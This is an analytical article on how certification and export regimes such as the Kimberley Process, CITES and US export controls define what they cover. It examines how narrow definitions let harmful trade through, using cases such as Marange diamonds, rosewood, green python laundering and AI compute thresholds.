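# How certification and export regimes define what they cover, from conflict diamonds to AI chips and models, and how narrow definitions are evaded

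## Certification, export licences and the definitions that set their scope

A certification regime makes trade in a good depend on a document certifying that the good, the firm behind it or its country of origin meets stated criteria. An export licensing regime requires a government's permission for a shipment. Governments use both to stop harmful trade, such as the sale of diamonds that fund a rebel army or of computer chips that a rival state could put to military use, while allowing other trade to continue. Each regime covers only what its legal text defines, so it does not restrict anything outside that definition, however harmful it is. Much of what a regime can achieve therefore depends on how its drafters define the good, whether it is a diamond, a chip or an AI model.

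### What certificates and licences do

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. An applicant seeks the certificate, an assessor checks the facts, a certifier signs, and an audience of buyers or officials relies on the signature. One body can fill several of these roles, and a company can certify itself, which creates a conflict of interest. However, the glossary entry *Certification* by Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, follows the international standard and reserves the word for attestation by a third party.

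A signature alone has little force. According to the entry *attestation* (2013) in Electropedia, an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, a statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. The force comes from a separate rule that makes something valuable, usually access to a market, depend on the certificate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) is such a rule for the Kimberley Process, the international scheme for rough diamonds. It bars rough diamonds from import unless they arrive in a sealed, tamper-resistant container with a certificate that a participating government's authority has validated.

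US export rules have the opposite default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a person may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations require one. The bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* explains how an exporter finds out. The exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the regulations. If it is not, the exporter has no obligations under them. If it is, the exporter finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, which gives a reason for control, and then looks up that reason and the destination on a country chart. An X where the two meet means that the shipment needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

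Items that match no entry on the list fall into a residual category called EAR99. A second set of prohibitions, on buyers, uses and conduct, still applies to them, as it does to every item subject to the regulations. Nobody may knowingly send such an item to a forbidden user or for a forbidden use without a licence. Lawyers call this type of clause a catch-all.

Exporters classify their own items, and a mistaken classification does not excuse exporting without a required licence. But the first person to interpret the definition often has a financial interest in the result.

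### Five elements of a scope definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) divides scope into what a regulation covers, whom it covers, and where and when it applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts the facts of a transaction by what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. Splitting each regime's text into five elements makes it easier to compare regimes as different as those for diamonds and AI models. The elements are the object, the threshold or harm that the text names, the person, the act and the exemptions. Place is then part of either the person (a firm based in some country) or the act (export to some country).

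In a hypothetical case, some mines wash a mineral called kelmite with mercury, which poisons the rivers downstream. A government bars registered dealers from exporting raw kelmite in lots above 10 kilograms without a certificate that the mine let no mercury into a river. Museum specimens are exempt. A registered dealer wants to send 12 kilograms of raw kelmite by road to a private collector abroad, and it comes from a mine that poisons its river. The rule covers this shipment, and no honest certifier would sign for it. Each row of the table changes only one element of this example.

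| Element | The rule as written | Narrower text that frees the shipment | Broader text that reaches other trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Raw kelmite | Kelmite ore (these stones are already out of the rock) | All kelmite, including polished stones |
| Threshold | Lots above 10 kg | Lots above 15 kg | Lots above 5 kg |
| Harm named | Mercury in a river | Mercury in drinking water (nobody drinks from this river) | Mercury or arsenic in a river |
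| Person | Registered dealers | Mining companies | Anyone |
| Act | Export | Export by sea | Export, or sale at home |
| Exemptions | Museum specimens | Specimens for museums and collectors | None |

After a change in the harm, unlike the other changes, the dealer still needs a certificate, but the shipment now qualifies for one.

A shipment needs a certificate only if it meets every element of the definition. It must be a covered object above the threshold, a covered person must be carrying out a covered act, and no exemption may apply. One narrow element can therefore exclude a shipment, however broad the others are. A government could extend the kelmite rule to every stone of every weight and still miss the whole trade if dealers sold domestically to buyers the rule does not name, and those buyers exported the stones.

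### Exclusion, avoidance, laundering and smuggling

When harmful kelmite still reaches foreign buyers, there are four quite different explanations, and people who discuss "loopholes" tend to run them together.

The drafters may have left the trade out on purpose, because they thought it harmless or too burdensome to control. The museum exemption is one example. Another is that the US export rules exclude most published software and technology, though the Bureau of Industry and Security still controls some published encryption software and firearm-production files.

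Avoidance is lawful. The dealer polishes the stones before shipping them, or sends two lots of 6 kilograms, and lies about neither. The U.S. Court of International Trade heard a case about steel wire rod from Mexico that was slightly thinner than the rod described in an antidumping order (an extra duty on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices). The order covered rod from 5.00 millimetres in diameter, and the disputed rod measured 4.75 millimetres. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into whether the thinner rod was just the covered product with a minor alteration. Deacero, the company opposing the department, replied that 4.75 mm rod had existed before the original investigation. US law allows such inquiries because it extends antidumping orders to articles "altered in form or appearance in minor respects", according to the text on CustomsMobile, an online copy of customs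 law. A product just outside an order's numerical limit can therefore still be covered.

To launder an illicit good into legitimate trade, a trader must falsely declare it as exempt or certified. US orders imposed duties on quartz surface products from China but excluded crushed glass. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that US customs found substantial evidence that an importer had declared quartz products as crushed glass. Laboratory samples did not meet the terms of the exclusion, and the importer began using a different tariff number a month after learning of the investigation. In the diamond trade, the Kimberley Process has warned that traders have come across fake certificates in the name of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

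Smuggling needs no declaration at all. The dealer hides the stones in a truck.

Evasion means breaking the rule, and it includes laundering, smuggling and other false statements, such as those about a good's origin or buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020) summarise two further customs findings, one that importers had routed Chinese plywood through Vietnam and another that importers had misidentified bedroom furniture or its manufacturer. The meanings of evasion and avoidance vary between fields. In tax, HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) treats evasion as always illegal and avoidance as bending the rules for an advantage that Parliament never intended, which already implies disapproval. The United Nations (2014) cautions that writers have not used the two terms precisely or uniformly. In trade, a neutral definition of avoidance is more useful, because some avoidance defeats a rule's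 purpose while some, such as a dealer switching to a clean mine, is what the rule was meant to achieve.

Under US customs law, an importer can evade a duty order only if the order covers the goods, so its scope has to be settled first. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for investigating claims of evasion of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* defines evasion as importing covered merchandise by means of a material false statement, act or omission that reduces the duty. An isolated clerical error does not count. If customs officers cannot tell whether the goods are covered, they must refer the question to the authority that administers the order.

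### The perfect-enforcement test

Most failures of certification and export regimes can be traced to either enforcement or definition. If the harmful trade would continue even with honest, well-equipped inspectors who caught every lie, the fault lies in the definition. Otherwise, it lies in enforcement.

Smuggling and laundering are enforcement failures, because under perfect enforcement officers would find the kelmite in the truck and recognise that the museum label is false. But even perfect enforcement would not stop the polished stones from crossing the border. Nor would it stop raw stones from a mine that uses no mercury but fills its river with arsenic, because those stones have a genuine certificate.

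Cihon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using terms from management research. *Symbol-substance decoupling* occurs when a certificate does not match the facts about the thing it certifies. *Means-ends decoupling* occurs when criteria, "even if properly enforced", fail to bring about the change their designers wanted. The remedies Cihon and colleagues collect for the first problem are continuous assessment and independent assessors who gather their own evidence. These do not fix the second problem, which requires different criteria.

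One weakness of the test is that it works only when people agree on which harm the rule should prevent. If the government that wrote the kelmite rule cared only about mercury, then arsenic doesn't make the rule a failure by that government's standard, and a critic who calls the rule broken is arguing that it should have had a wider aim. In many disputes about certification, both sides read the text correctly but disagree about what the rule should aim to prevent.

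The test's other weak point is that some definitions are harder to enforce than others. The quartz case counts as an enforcement failure, since an inspector who knew the facts would have charged the duty. But establishing those facts took laboratory samples and marketing materials, and an exclusion that an officer could check by eye would have been harder for the importer to exploit. Even when the test identifies an enforcement failure, the easiest fix may be to change the wording.

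### Proxies and their two errors

A customs officer cannot tell from looking at a stone whether mining it poisoned a river. Cihon and colleagues use the term *Potemkin attributes* for facts that outsiders cannot discover without inside information, and their main example is how a product was made. The harm a rule targets is often such a fact, or it has not happened yet and depends on what a buyer will do. Drafters therefore use a measurable proxy for the harm, such as the weight of a lot, the diameter of a rod or the speed of a chip.

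There are legal as well as practical reasons for this. Schuett derives a list of requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. People must be able to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition (precision), with little effort and from information they normally have (practicability). "Kelmite that damages the environment" would do badly on both requirements, while "lots above 10 kilograms" does well. Schuett also asks that a definition survive technical change (flexibility), and fixed numbers tend to do worse on this requirement.

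No proxy matches the harm it stands for in every case. In Schuett's terms, a definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should have included, and over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective. A definition can be both. Schuett observes that a law defining AI as a system able to achieve goals in the world would cover harmless game-playing programs but leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal. These errors lie in the definition itself, whereas an assessor can make mistakes even under a perfect definition, such as certifying a mine that fails the criteria.

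Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose that 100 lots of kelmite are exported each year, 20 of them from mines that poison rivers, and that lots over 10 kilograms need a certificate. If 14 of the harmful lots and 30 of the 80 clean ones weigh more than that, the rule misses 6 harmful lots and requires certificates for 30 clean ones. Suppose that lowering the threshold to 5 kilograms catches 18 of the harmful lots and 55 of the clean ones. The rule then misses only 2 harmful lots, but 25 more clean lots need certificates, about six for each extra harmful lot caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what a certificate costs and how bad the poisoning is.

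These figures hold only if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the weight threshold. Once dealers know the threshold, those with something to hide can pack 9-kilogram lots to stay under it, which makes weight a worse guide to harm than when the drafters chose it.

### Training compute, AI chips, weights and fine-tuning

Rules for AI also depend on proxies, and understanding them requires a few technical terms. A current AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *training*, a computer processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at a particular task. Using the trained model to answer requests is called *inference*.

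*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation with numbers in a format that computers use for precise work. FLOP per second measures speed rather than the total amount. *AI chips* are high-end processors for this kind of work, which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then 10,000 of them running at full speed for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) perform 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so a run of that size would take longer or need more chips.

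Export rules set performance limits for chips, and several laws pick out the most advanced models by their training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why these measures appeal to lawmakers. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, a few firms dominate key steps in making them, and computing power is easy to measure and report. More training compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

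Yet the same paper calls training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do. Some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than the largest models use, and fine-tuning makes a model more useful while typically taking much less compute than the original training. The concept of export also fits chips better than models, because a chip has to be physically shipped across a border, while a trained model is a file of weights that its holder can easily copy and share.

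## Conflict diamonds: a definition tied to rebel groups

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for much of their fighting with diamonds. According to IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), conflicts of this kind led to hundreds of thousands of deaths in Africa. UN sanctions did not keep the stones out of the legitimate trade. In 2000 the South African government brought producing states, the industry and civil society groups together in the town of Kimberley, according to The Indian Express's *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026). On 1 January 2003, participants in the resulting Kimberley Process began certifying rough diamonds as free of any link to conflict. Rough diamonds, unlike files of model weights, have to cross borders physically, so the scheme can rely on customs officers to open parcels and weigh the contents.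 It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union and its members count as one.

### What counts as a conflict diamond

The scheme's core document, which the Council of the European Union annexed to its 2002 regulation, defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds "used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict aimed at undermining ...". A stone must meet every condition in this definition, and each condition excludes some diamonds.

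*Rough* means unworked, or simply sawn, cleaved or bruted (ground into a basic round shape). The scheme no longer covers a stone once a cutter polishes it. The drafters considered a slightly broader definition in an earlier text, the South African Government's *Kimberley Process Working Document*, which also covered stones that were "only partially polished".

The phrase "rebel movements or their allies" leaves out soldiers, police and company guards, unless they side with rebels. The core document defines "parcel" and "transit" but not "rebel movement" or "legitimate government". This omission matters when rebels win, because an army that captures the capital may call itself the government and take over the office that issues the certificates.

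The phrase *to finance conflict* makes the definition depend on how the money is used. Diamonds mined with forced labour are therefore not conflict diamonds if the mine owner spends the profits on villas.

The core document's phrase "aimed at undermining legitimate governments" is narrower than the language the UN General Assembly had used two years earlier. The Assembly's resolution 55/56 referred to rebels financing "their military activities" and gave attempts to overthrow governments only as an example. Two rebel groups fighting each other over a mine fit that wording, but they fit the core document's only if someone can show that the fighting is also directed at the government.

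The core document adds that these are diamonds "as described in" Security Council resolutions that remain in effect or similar ones adopted later, and as understood in General Assembly resolution 55/56. It is unclear whether this clause illustrates the definition or limits it. If it limits the definition, stones count as conflict diamonds only when a Security Council resolution has described the conflict they finance, and any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution.

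The reference to the Council also shows that the definition can cover a government, but only as an ally of rebels. Resolution 1343 of 2001, one of those the core document recalls, imposed sanctions on Liberia's government for supporting the rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone.

### Certificates, seals and suspension

Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, someone exporting stones from the EU must prove that the stones entered it lawfully. The authority may accept a signed declaration as proof if the exporter belongs to an approved trade organisation. Officials check the contents of every container, or of those selected by a risk analysis, against the certificate. The authority is then responsible for sealing the container, and the exporter has two months to ship it. When a shipment arrives in the EU, officials make the same check, again on all or some containers. They confirm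 the import within ten working days or detain the shipment.

In a producing country, the same system depends on the government's internal controls, which are supposed to keep conflict stones out of the parcels it certifies. The certificate is mostly the government's assurance about where its diamonds came from, because origin is harder to verify than weight and value, which officials can check directly. Traders may mix stones from several countries in one parcel, and the EU's monthly reports give the country of origin only "where known".

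Other participants check that word through peer review. Teams of officials, industry representatives and civil society members visit a country to examine its controls, but they need the host government's consent. The Kimberley Process says in *Find answers to the big challenges we face* that it has no permanent offices or staff, and its chair changes each year. By May 2026 it had a secretariat that faced a serious funding problem, according to *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*, published by GJEPC, India's gem and jewellery export council.

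The scheme's strongest sanction is to suspend or remove a country, which then loses nearly every lawful buyer because participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo, which could not explain where the large volume of diamonds it exported had come from. The scheme is fairly well designed to detect bookkeeping problems and smuggling of this kind.

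### Marange, Angola and Russia

In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army moved into the Marange diamond field to drive out thousands of small-scale miners. Human Rights Watch reported the following year that soldiers had killed more than 200 people and forced adults and children to dig. There was no rebel movement at Marange, so the diamonds mined there did not meet the definition of conflict diamonds.

The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange in November 2009, but its grounds were Zimbabwe's weak controls and the smuggling of stones out of the field. Two years later its participants agreed to let exports resume. The main failure was in the definition, because even if perfect enforcement had stopped the smuggling, the army could still have exported its stones through official channels with genuine certificates.

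Angola's diamonds were one of the reasons for creating the scheme. UNITA, the rebel army that sold them, lost its war in 2002. In 2011 the Angolan journalist Rafael Marques published accounts of killings and torture in the country's north-eastern diamond region, which he attributed to soldiers and private security guards. Honest inspectors could still have certified every stone from these mines. To cover these abuses, the drafters would have to change both the perpetrator and the harm in the definition. Replacing "rebel movements" with "anyone who is armed" would not be enough, because the guards were protecting a business, not financing a war.

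Russian diamonds arguably finance an attack on a legitimate government, but they fall outside the definition because Russia's government is not a rebel movement. The Rio Times' *Africa Mines Over Half the World's Diamonds* (2026) reports from the scheme's own statistics that Russia mined stones worth US$3.34 billion in 2024, about 35 per cent of world value. The Russian state is a major shareholder in Alrosa, which mines nearly all of them, so part of the income reaches the government that invaded Ukraine in 2022.

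Even perfect enforcement of the scheme would not block Russian diamonds. Russia had backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine since 2014, much as Liberia supported rebels in Sierra Leone, and could be called the separatists' ally. But the Liberian case rested on a Security Council resolution, and Russia can veto any resolution about itself. The G7 governments banned Russian diamonds themselves, outside the scheme.

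### The Central African Republic

In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka captured the capital of the Central African Republic, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country two months later. The rebels had been selling rough diamonds to pay for a war against the government, so their trade fitted the definition of conflict diamonds well, at least until they took power.

The problem was enforcing the suspension. A UN panel of experts estimated in 2014 that traders had smuggled 140,000 carats out of the country since it began. Once smuggled stones reach a neighbouring country, a trader can declare them as local production and get a genuine certificate. This is laundering in the sense used earlier, and perfect enforcement would end it.

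From 2015 the scheme allowed exports from zones it judged free of armed groups. At the 2019 plenary, its annual decision-making meeting, the scheme and the country's government agreed on looser monitoring of those exports, according to IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform*. The Kimberley Process (2024) announced in November 2024 that its Dubai plenary had readmitted the country after a "decade-long ban".

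Readmission gives honest miners a legal market again, which removes one reason to smuggle, but it is poor evidence that rebels have stopped selling diamonds. Two years later, News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026) still describes illicit diamonds as funding armed groups in the region.

Digital certificates may help with part of this. The United Arab Emirates issued its first one alongside the compulsory paper certificate and presented it at the New Delhi plenary on 30 November 2026, as Al Bayan reports in *The UAE launches the first smart certificate for rough diamonds* (2026). The receiving authority can scan a code to confirm who issued the certificate and when. This would expose a forgery but not a genuine certificate based on a false declaration of origin, although the developers hope eventually to link shipments to independently verified origin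 data.

The definition leaves a gap even in this case. In 2023 the EU and the United States sanctioned Diamville, a diamond trader in the Central African Republic that they linked to the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Because Wagner was fighting on the government's side, the definition did not cover its diamonds even if they paid for violence, though it did cover diamonds sold by the rebels Wagner was fighting.

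### What the 99.8 per cent measures

Officials often sum up the scheme's success in a single figure. At the opening of the 2019 plenary, India's commerce secretary credited the Kimberley Process with ensuring that 99.8 per cent of the world's diamonds are conflict-free (Rough & Polished, *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting under way in New Delhi*, 2019).

Other sources use the 99.8 per cent figure differently. An early description published by EDGE Funders, a network of charitable foundations, gives it as the participants' share of global rough diamond production, as did News India Times in November 2026. The Indian Express says participants "actively prevent 99.8% of the worldwide trade", presumably meaning the trade in conflict diamonds.

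Membership is by far the most plausible origin of the number. The numerator is then every carat mined in a participating country, including those from Marange, from Angola's violent mines and from Russia. Dividing it by world production measures how much of the industry has joined, but not how many of those stones financed a war. EDGE Funders gave the same number when the scheme had 45 participants as News India Times did when it had 60. A real measurement of conflict diamonds would probably have changed during the war in the Central African Republic.

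A true conflict-free share would be 1 − C/T, where C is the value of the stones that meet the definition of a conflict diamond and T is the value of all rough diamonds. Narrowing the definition reduces C and raises the share without changing anything at the mines.

World diamond production was worth US$9.53 billion in 2024, according to figures reported by The Rio Times. If conflict diamonds under the rebel-group definition made up 0.2 per cent of that, they would be worth about US$19 million. Counting all Russian stones as conflict diamonds would add US$3.34 billion and reduce the conflict-free share to about 65 per cent. Adding Angola's US$1.41 billion would reduce it to about 50 per cent. Counting all of Angola's output is too harsh, since nobody has shown that abuses taint every mine there, but even a fraction of it would exceed the 0.2 per cent.

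The Kimberley Process also claims that conflict diamonds have fallen from 15 per cent of the market in the 1990s to 1 per cent today, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). This is at least an attempt to measure the right thing, though 1 per cent is five times the share that the other slogan implies. IDEX Online, a diamond trade publication, considers the scheme largely effective but adds that the figures cover only rebel financing.

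It is unclear how much of the fall the scheme caused. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before any participant had issued a certificate, so conflict diamonds would have become much rarer in 2003 anyway. To isolate the scheme's effect, a study would have to compare otherwise similar mining areas that the scheme affected to different degrees. The drop from 15 to 1 per cent involves no such comparison, so it could have occurred whether the scheme did a great deal or very little to stop rebels from returning to the market.

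### Attempts to change the definition

Every participant must consent to any change. The core document's preamble commits them to consensus and to full respect for state sovereignty, which makes it hard to adopt a definition that some governments regard as aimed at them.

Two of the organisations that helped build the scheme gave up on it. Global Witness, whose investigations had made conflict diamonds a public issue in the 1990s, left in December 2011, a month after participants agreed to let Marange exports resume. IMPACT left in December 2017, and the title of its paper from that month, *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds*, summarises the objection. A buyer who hears "conflict-free" is likely to imagine a stone that no one was beaten or killed to obtain, but the certificate means only that the stone did not finance rebels. On this view, the scheme does some harm because its reassurance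 makes buyers less likely to ask further questions.

Other groups stayed, as the Civil Society Coalition, and pressed for a broader definition. The coalition may speak at meetings but has no vote. In 2019, at the end of a three-year reform cycle, advocates wanted the definition to cover sexual violence, torture and abuses by public and private security forces, according to National Jeweler's *KP Again Can’t Agree on ‘Conflict,’ Eases Restrictions on CAR* (2019). The New Delhi plenary could not agree on this. The coalition said afterwards that certificates still gave no guarantee that a diamond was not "tainted with blood". Stephane Fischler, then president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, was more hopeful because some African governments had until recently refused even to discuss human rights in this context.

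Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the question more urgent and consensus harder to reach. Fischler's successor, Edward Asscher, told the 2022 meeting in Gaborone that failing to agree on a new definition was "not an option" (IDEX Online, *WDC Chief*), but the participants did not agree on one.

In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, submitted its own text. Diamond World's *Kimberley Process edges closer to expanding definition of conflict diamonds* notes that the exact wording was not public. Creamer Media's *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (2025) outlines the reform package that went to the Dubai plenary that November. The package would have extended the definition to militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies and other non-state groups, and added armed conflict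 and "systematic or widespread violence" to the harms.

Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU wanted the definition to include state forces too, but the African producers refused. The table applies three versions of the definition to the cases above, as far as the published summaries of the proposals allow.

| Source of the violence | Existing definition | Non-state groups added | State forces added as well |
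|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels in the Central African Republic | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mercenaries fighting for a government | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Private guards at Angolan mines | Not covered | Covered if the violence is systematic or widespread | Same |
| Soldiers at Marange | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Russia's army, funded partly by diamonds | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

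The five days of talks in Dubai ended without agreement, and those present disagreed about whom to blame. According to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025), the World Diamond Council said a "small number" of participants had blocked a text with wide support. Ahmed Bin Sulayem, the Emirati official who chaired the meeting, accused "a handful of states" of importing a geopolitical dispute. But Jaff Bamenjo, coordinator of the Civil Society Coalition, said vetoes "came from all sides".

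Bamenjo's account fits the facts better. IDEX Online counts 32 dissenting countries, but 27 of them are EU members that share one seat, so only six participants dissented. Yet the broader text also failed because the African producers, Russia and its allies would not accept it, so each side used its power to block the other's proposal.

The producers argued that including state forces went beyond the scheme's purpose and would politicise it. Critics tend to underrate this argument. Under the existing definition, no participant has to judge another's army. If state forces were included, a government could lose its lawful diamond exports because of what some of its soldiers had done, and its judges would include rival producers and former colonial powers. These countries have a lot at stake, as members of the African association account for about 60 per cent of rough production, according to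 India's commerce secretary in Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). India's ambassador to the UN made a related point that November, warning that supply-chain standards should not become "disguised barriers to trade for developing countries", as News India Times reported.

It is also doubtful that a scheme with a fragile secretariat, whose inspectors need the host's permission, could investigate an army. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, answers with the principle that money from rough diamonds must never fund "conflicts of any kind". A practical answer is that the government issuing the certificates usually commands the soldiers, so an exemption for state forces applies where the certifier has the most to hide.

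The industry considered the compromise worth having. After the deadlock, Feriel Zerouki, the council's president in 2025, said some countries had signalled that African miners' lives were "not as valuable as lives elsewhere". She had opened the plenary by asking for more than the compromise. Parker (2025), in *WDC president calls for decision to be made on modernised definition*, describes a council proposal that included systemic violence by state or private security forces, forced labour, child labour and corruption.

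Whether the Western governments were right to refuse the narrower text depends on what they expected to happen next. That text would have immediately covered mercenaries and perhaps the Angolan guards, but it would also have written the exemption for states into a new definition. Producers who wanted to repair the reputation of their diamonds would then have had less reason to negotiate again. After the refusal, the rebel-only wording stayed in force, and the scheme covered none of the additional violence.

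Companies can go further than the Kimberley Process requires. The World Diamond Council revised its System of Warranties in September 2026 to include human rights, labour rights and corruption, according to IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect*. Sellers make these warranties on invoices for rough diamonds, polished stones and jewellery. The system is voluntary, so a seller can stay out and still ship rough diamonds with a Kimberley certificate.

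The participants met again in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, the council's new president, told the opening session that they did not need another three years of review. "We need a decision on two words," he said. IDEX Online published his remarks the next day without identifying the words. He may have meant "conflict diamonds", since he ended by asking for a definition of a conflict diamond that "works for today and tomorrow", or a phrase such as "state actors", which would match the dispute in Dubai. No outcome had been reported by 4 December, the last scheduled day of the meeting.

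## Processed, recycled and captive-bred goods: exemptions that admit illicit trade

The Kimberley Process stops covering a diamond once it is polished. Other trade regimes also exempt goods because of their history, such as worked wood, farm-bred animals and recycled gold. These exemptions usually have a sensible purpose. Requiring a permit for every clarinet would burden musicians and save few trees, and selling farm-bred snakes can spare wild ones. But traders can also use the exemptions to sell illicit goods, either by processing the goods until they qualify (avoidance) or by falsely declaring them exempt (laundering).

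### Rosewood planks, chair legs and guitars

More than 180 countries have agreed to control trade in the species listed under CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. The treaty bars nearly all commercial trade in wild specimens of Appendix I species. Exporters of Appendix II species need a permit, which the exporting country should issue only if the harvest was legal and does not threaten the species. For plants, an annotation states which parts and products the listing covers.

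In 2013 CITES member countries listed Siamese rosewood, a dense red timber that Chinese furniture makers prize, but an annotation limited the listing to logs, sawn wood and veneer sheets. A plank shaped into a chair leg no longer counted as sawn wood, so it could be exported without a CITES permit even if the tree had come from a national park. Felling the tree was still a crime in Thailand, so trade in the same piece of wood could involve both evasion of Thai law and legal avoidance of CITES controls.

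Thailand complained that traders were using this route, and in 2016 the members adopted an annotation that covers nearly every part and product of the tree. Thailand had an interest in making this claim because it wanted a stricter listing, but traders did have an obvious incentive. The wood was going to a furniture maker anyway, so the extra carving cost the exporter almost nothing.

The same conference listed the rest of the rosewood genus, *Dalbergia*, and this time the drafters started with a broad definition. The listing required permits for commercial trade in rosewood products in any shape or form, according to *CITES Update 2019* (2019) by the American guitar maker Taylor Guitars. Non-commercial shipments of up to 10 kilograms were exempt, so a guitarist could tour with an instrument without a permit, but a factory needed one to export guitars. In a submission that CITES circulated,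 music organisations objected that instruments make up "an extremely small proportion" of the world rosewood trade and that controlling them brought no conservation benefit.

CITES's *Draft revised annotation #15, proposed definitions, and draft decision* sets out two changes, which took effect in November 2019. Finished musical instruments, with their finished parts and accessories, became exempt at any weight. The exemption for shipments of up to 10 kilograms now applies to finished products, whether or not the shipment is commercial. A company can therefore split a large order of finished rosewood boxes into parcels small enough to need no permit.

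The members had thus restored an exemption for processed wood three years after closing one, though the new one is much harder to abuse. CITES defines a "finished musical instrument" as one that falls under the customs chapter for instruments and is ready to play or needs only the fitting of parts. Building a guitar takes skilled work and uses little wood, and nobody who wants rosewood for a cabinet would buy a guitar to get it. Carving a chair leg costs little and brings the wood closer to what its buyer wants. An exemption for processed goods is fairly safe if the processing costs more than the permit would, or makes the good useless to the buyers whose demand causes the harm.

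Pearle, a European federation of performing-arts employers, writes in its *Statement on CITES Appendix II Annotation 15* that the revision eased cross-border movement and spared officials unnecessary permit work. Its members benefit from the exemption, so the statement is weak evidence about how the exemption affects the trees. CITES later commissioned case studies of the exemptions' effects on the listed species. Enforcement problems remain for wood the listing does cover. In February 2025 CITES asked Mozambique for inspections that could intercept illegal shipments of *Dalbergia melanoxylon*, the African blackwood used for clarinets.

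### Russian diamonds cut in India

Customs law usually treats a good as a product of the last country that substantially transformed it, and polishing a rough diamond counts as such a transformation. When the United States banned Russian diamonds in 2022, a stone that Alrosa had mined in Siberia could still enter lawfully as an Indian product if an Indian workshop had cut it. The gap was large because India cuts and polishes over 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, according to IPIS's *A tale of two diamond certification schemes* (2024).

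The G7 countries and the EU closed this loophole on paper by treating diamonds mined in Russia as Russian, wherever they were cut. They banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from 1 January 2024. On 1 March they extended the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries, if they weighed at least 1 carat (0.2 grams), and on 1 September they lowered the limit to 0.5 carats. A US executive order of December 2023 had already authorised import bans on such goods even if they had been substantially transformed abroad.

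Officials cannot easily check this new definition, because nobody can tell by looking at a polished diamond which mine it came from. Kimberley certificates are little help, since IPIS reports that mixed-origin certificates accompanied over 65 per cent of the rough diamond trade by volume in 2023. The EU therefore planned to register every rough stone above 0.5 carats on a blockchain-based ledger, but when the ban began it had apparently not agreed with the United States on how to trace a stone through the cutting workshop. It later postponed compulsory tracing. The new definition corrects the flaw in the old one, but it is an improvement only if tracing makes it enforceable.

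Even with perfect tracing, the weight limits leave out some Russian stones. Cutting often removes around half of a rough stone's weight, so a 0.9-carat Russian stone can become a 0.45-carat polished stone, below the limit for stones cut abroad. The G7 probably accepted this because tracing a tiny stone costs about as much as tracing a large one and protects far less revenue. The same cost worries small-scale miners, who produce an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's diamonds by volume. IPIS warns that buyers may stop sourcing from countries with many such miners, most of them in Africa, although the ban is aimed at Russia.

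### Green pythons and the captive-bred label

CITES members attach a source code to each animal in trade. Code C, for captive-bred animals, requires that the parents mated in captivity, that the farm acquired its breeding stock legally, and that it has produced a second generation or uses methods shown to produce one. An animal born in captivity that doesn't meet these conditions gets code F. Captive-bred animals face lighter controls than wild ones, and some national laws allow only captive-bred animals to be exported.

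According to *An assessment of the impact of the pet trade* (Waller and Lichtschein, 2015), Indonesian law protects the green python, a small tree snake that collectors keep for its colours, and permits only captive-bred exports. Wild-caught and captive-bred snakes can look identical, so a wild-caught snake can pass as a legal export if its permit carries the one-letter code for captive-bred animals.

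In *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms*, Lyons and Natusch (2011) investigated the captive-bred label by surveying wildlife traders in the provinces of Maluku, West Papua and Papua between August 2009 and April 2011. They recorded 4,227 illegally collected green pythons and traced snakes from the place of capture to farms in Jakarta, which were to export them as pets. Waller and Lichtschein's breakdown of the survey, whose total is two snakes higher, lists 94 visits to 13 traders. One trader on the island of Biak accounted for 3,831 of the snakes, about 91 per cent.

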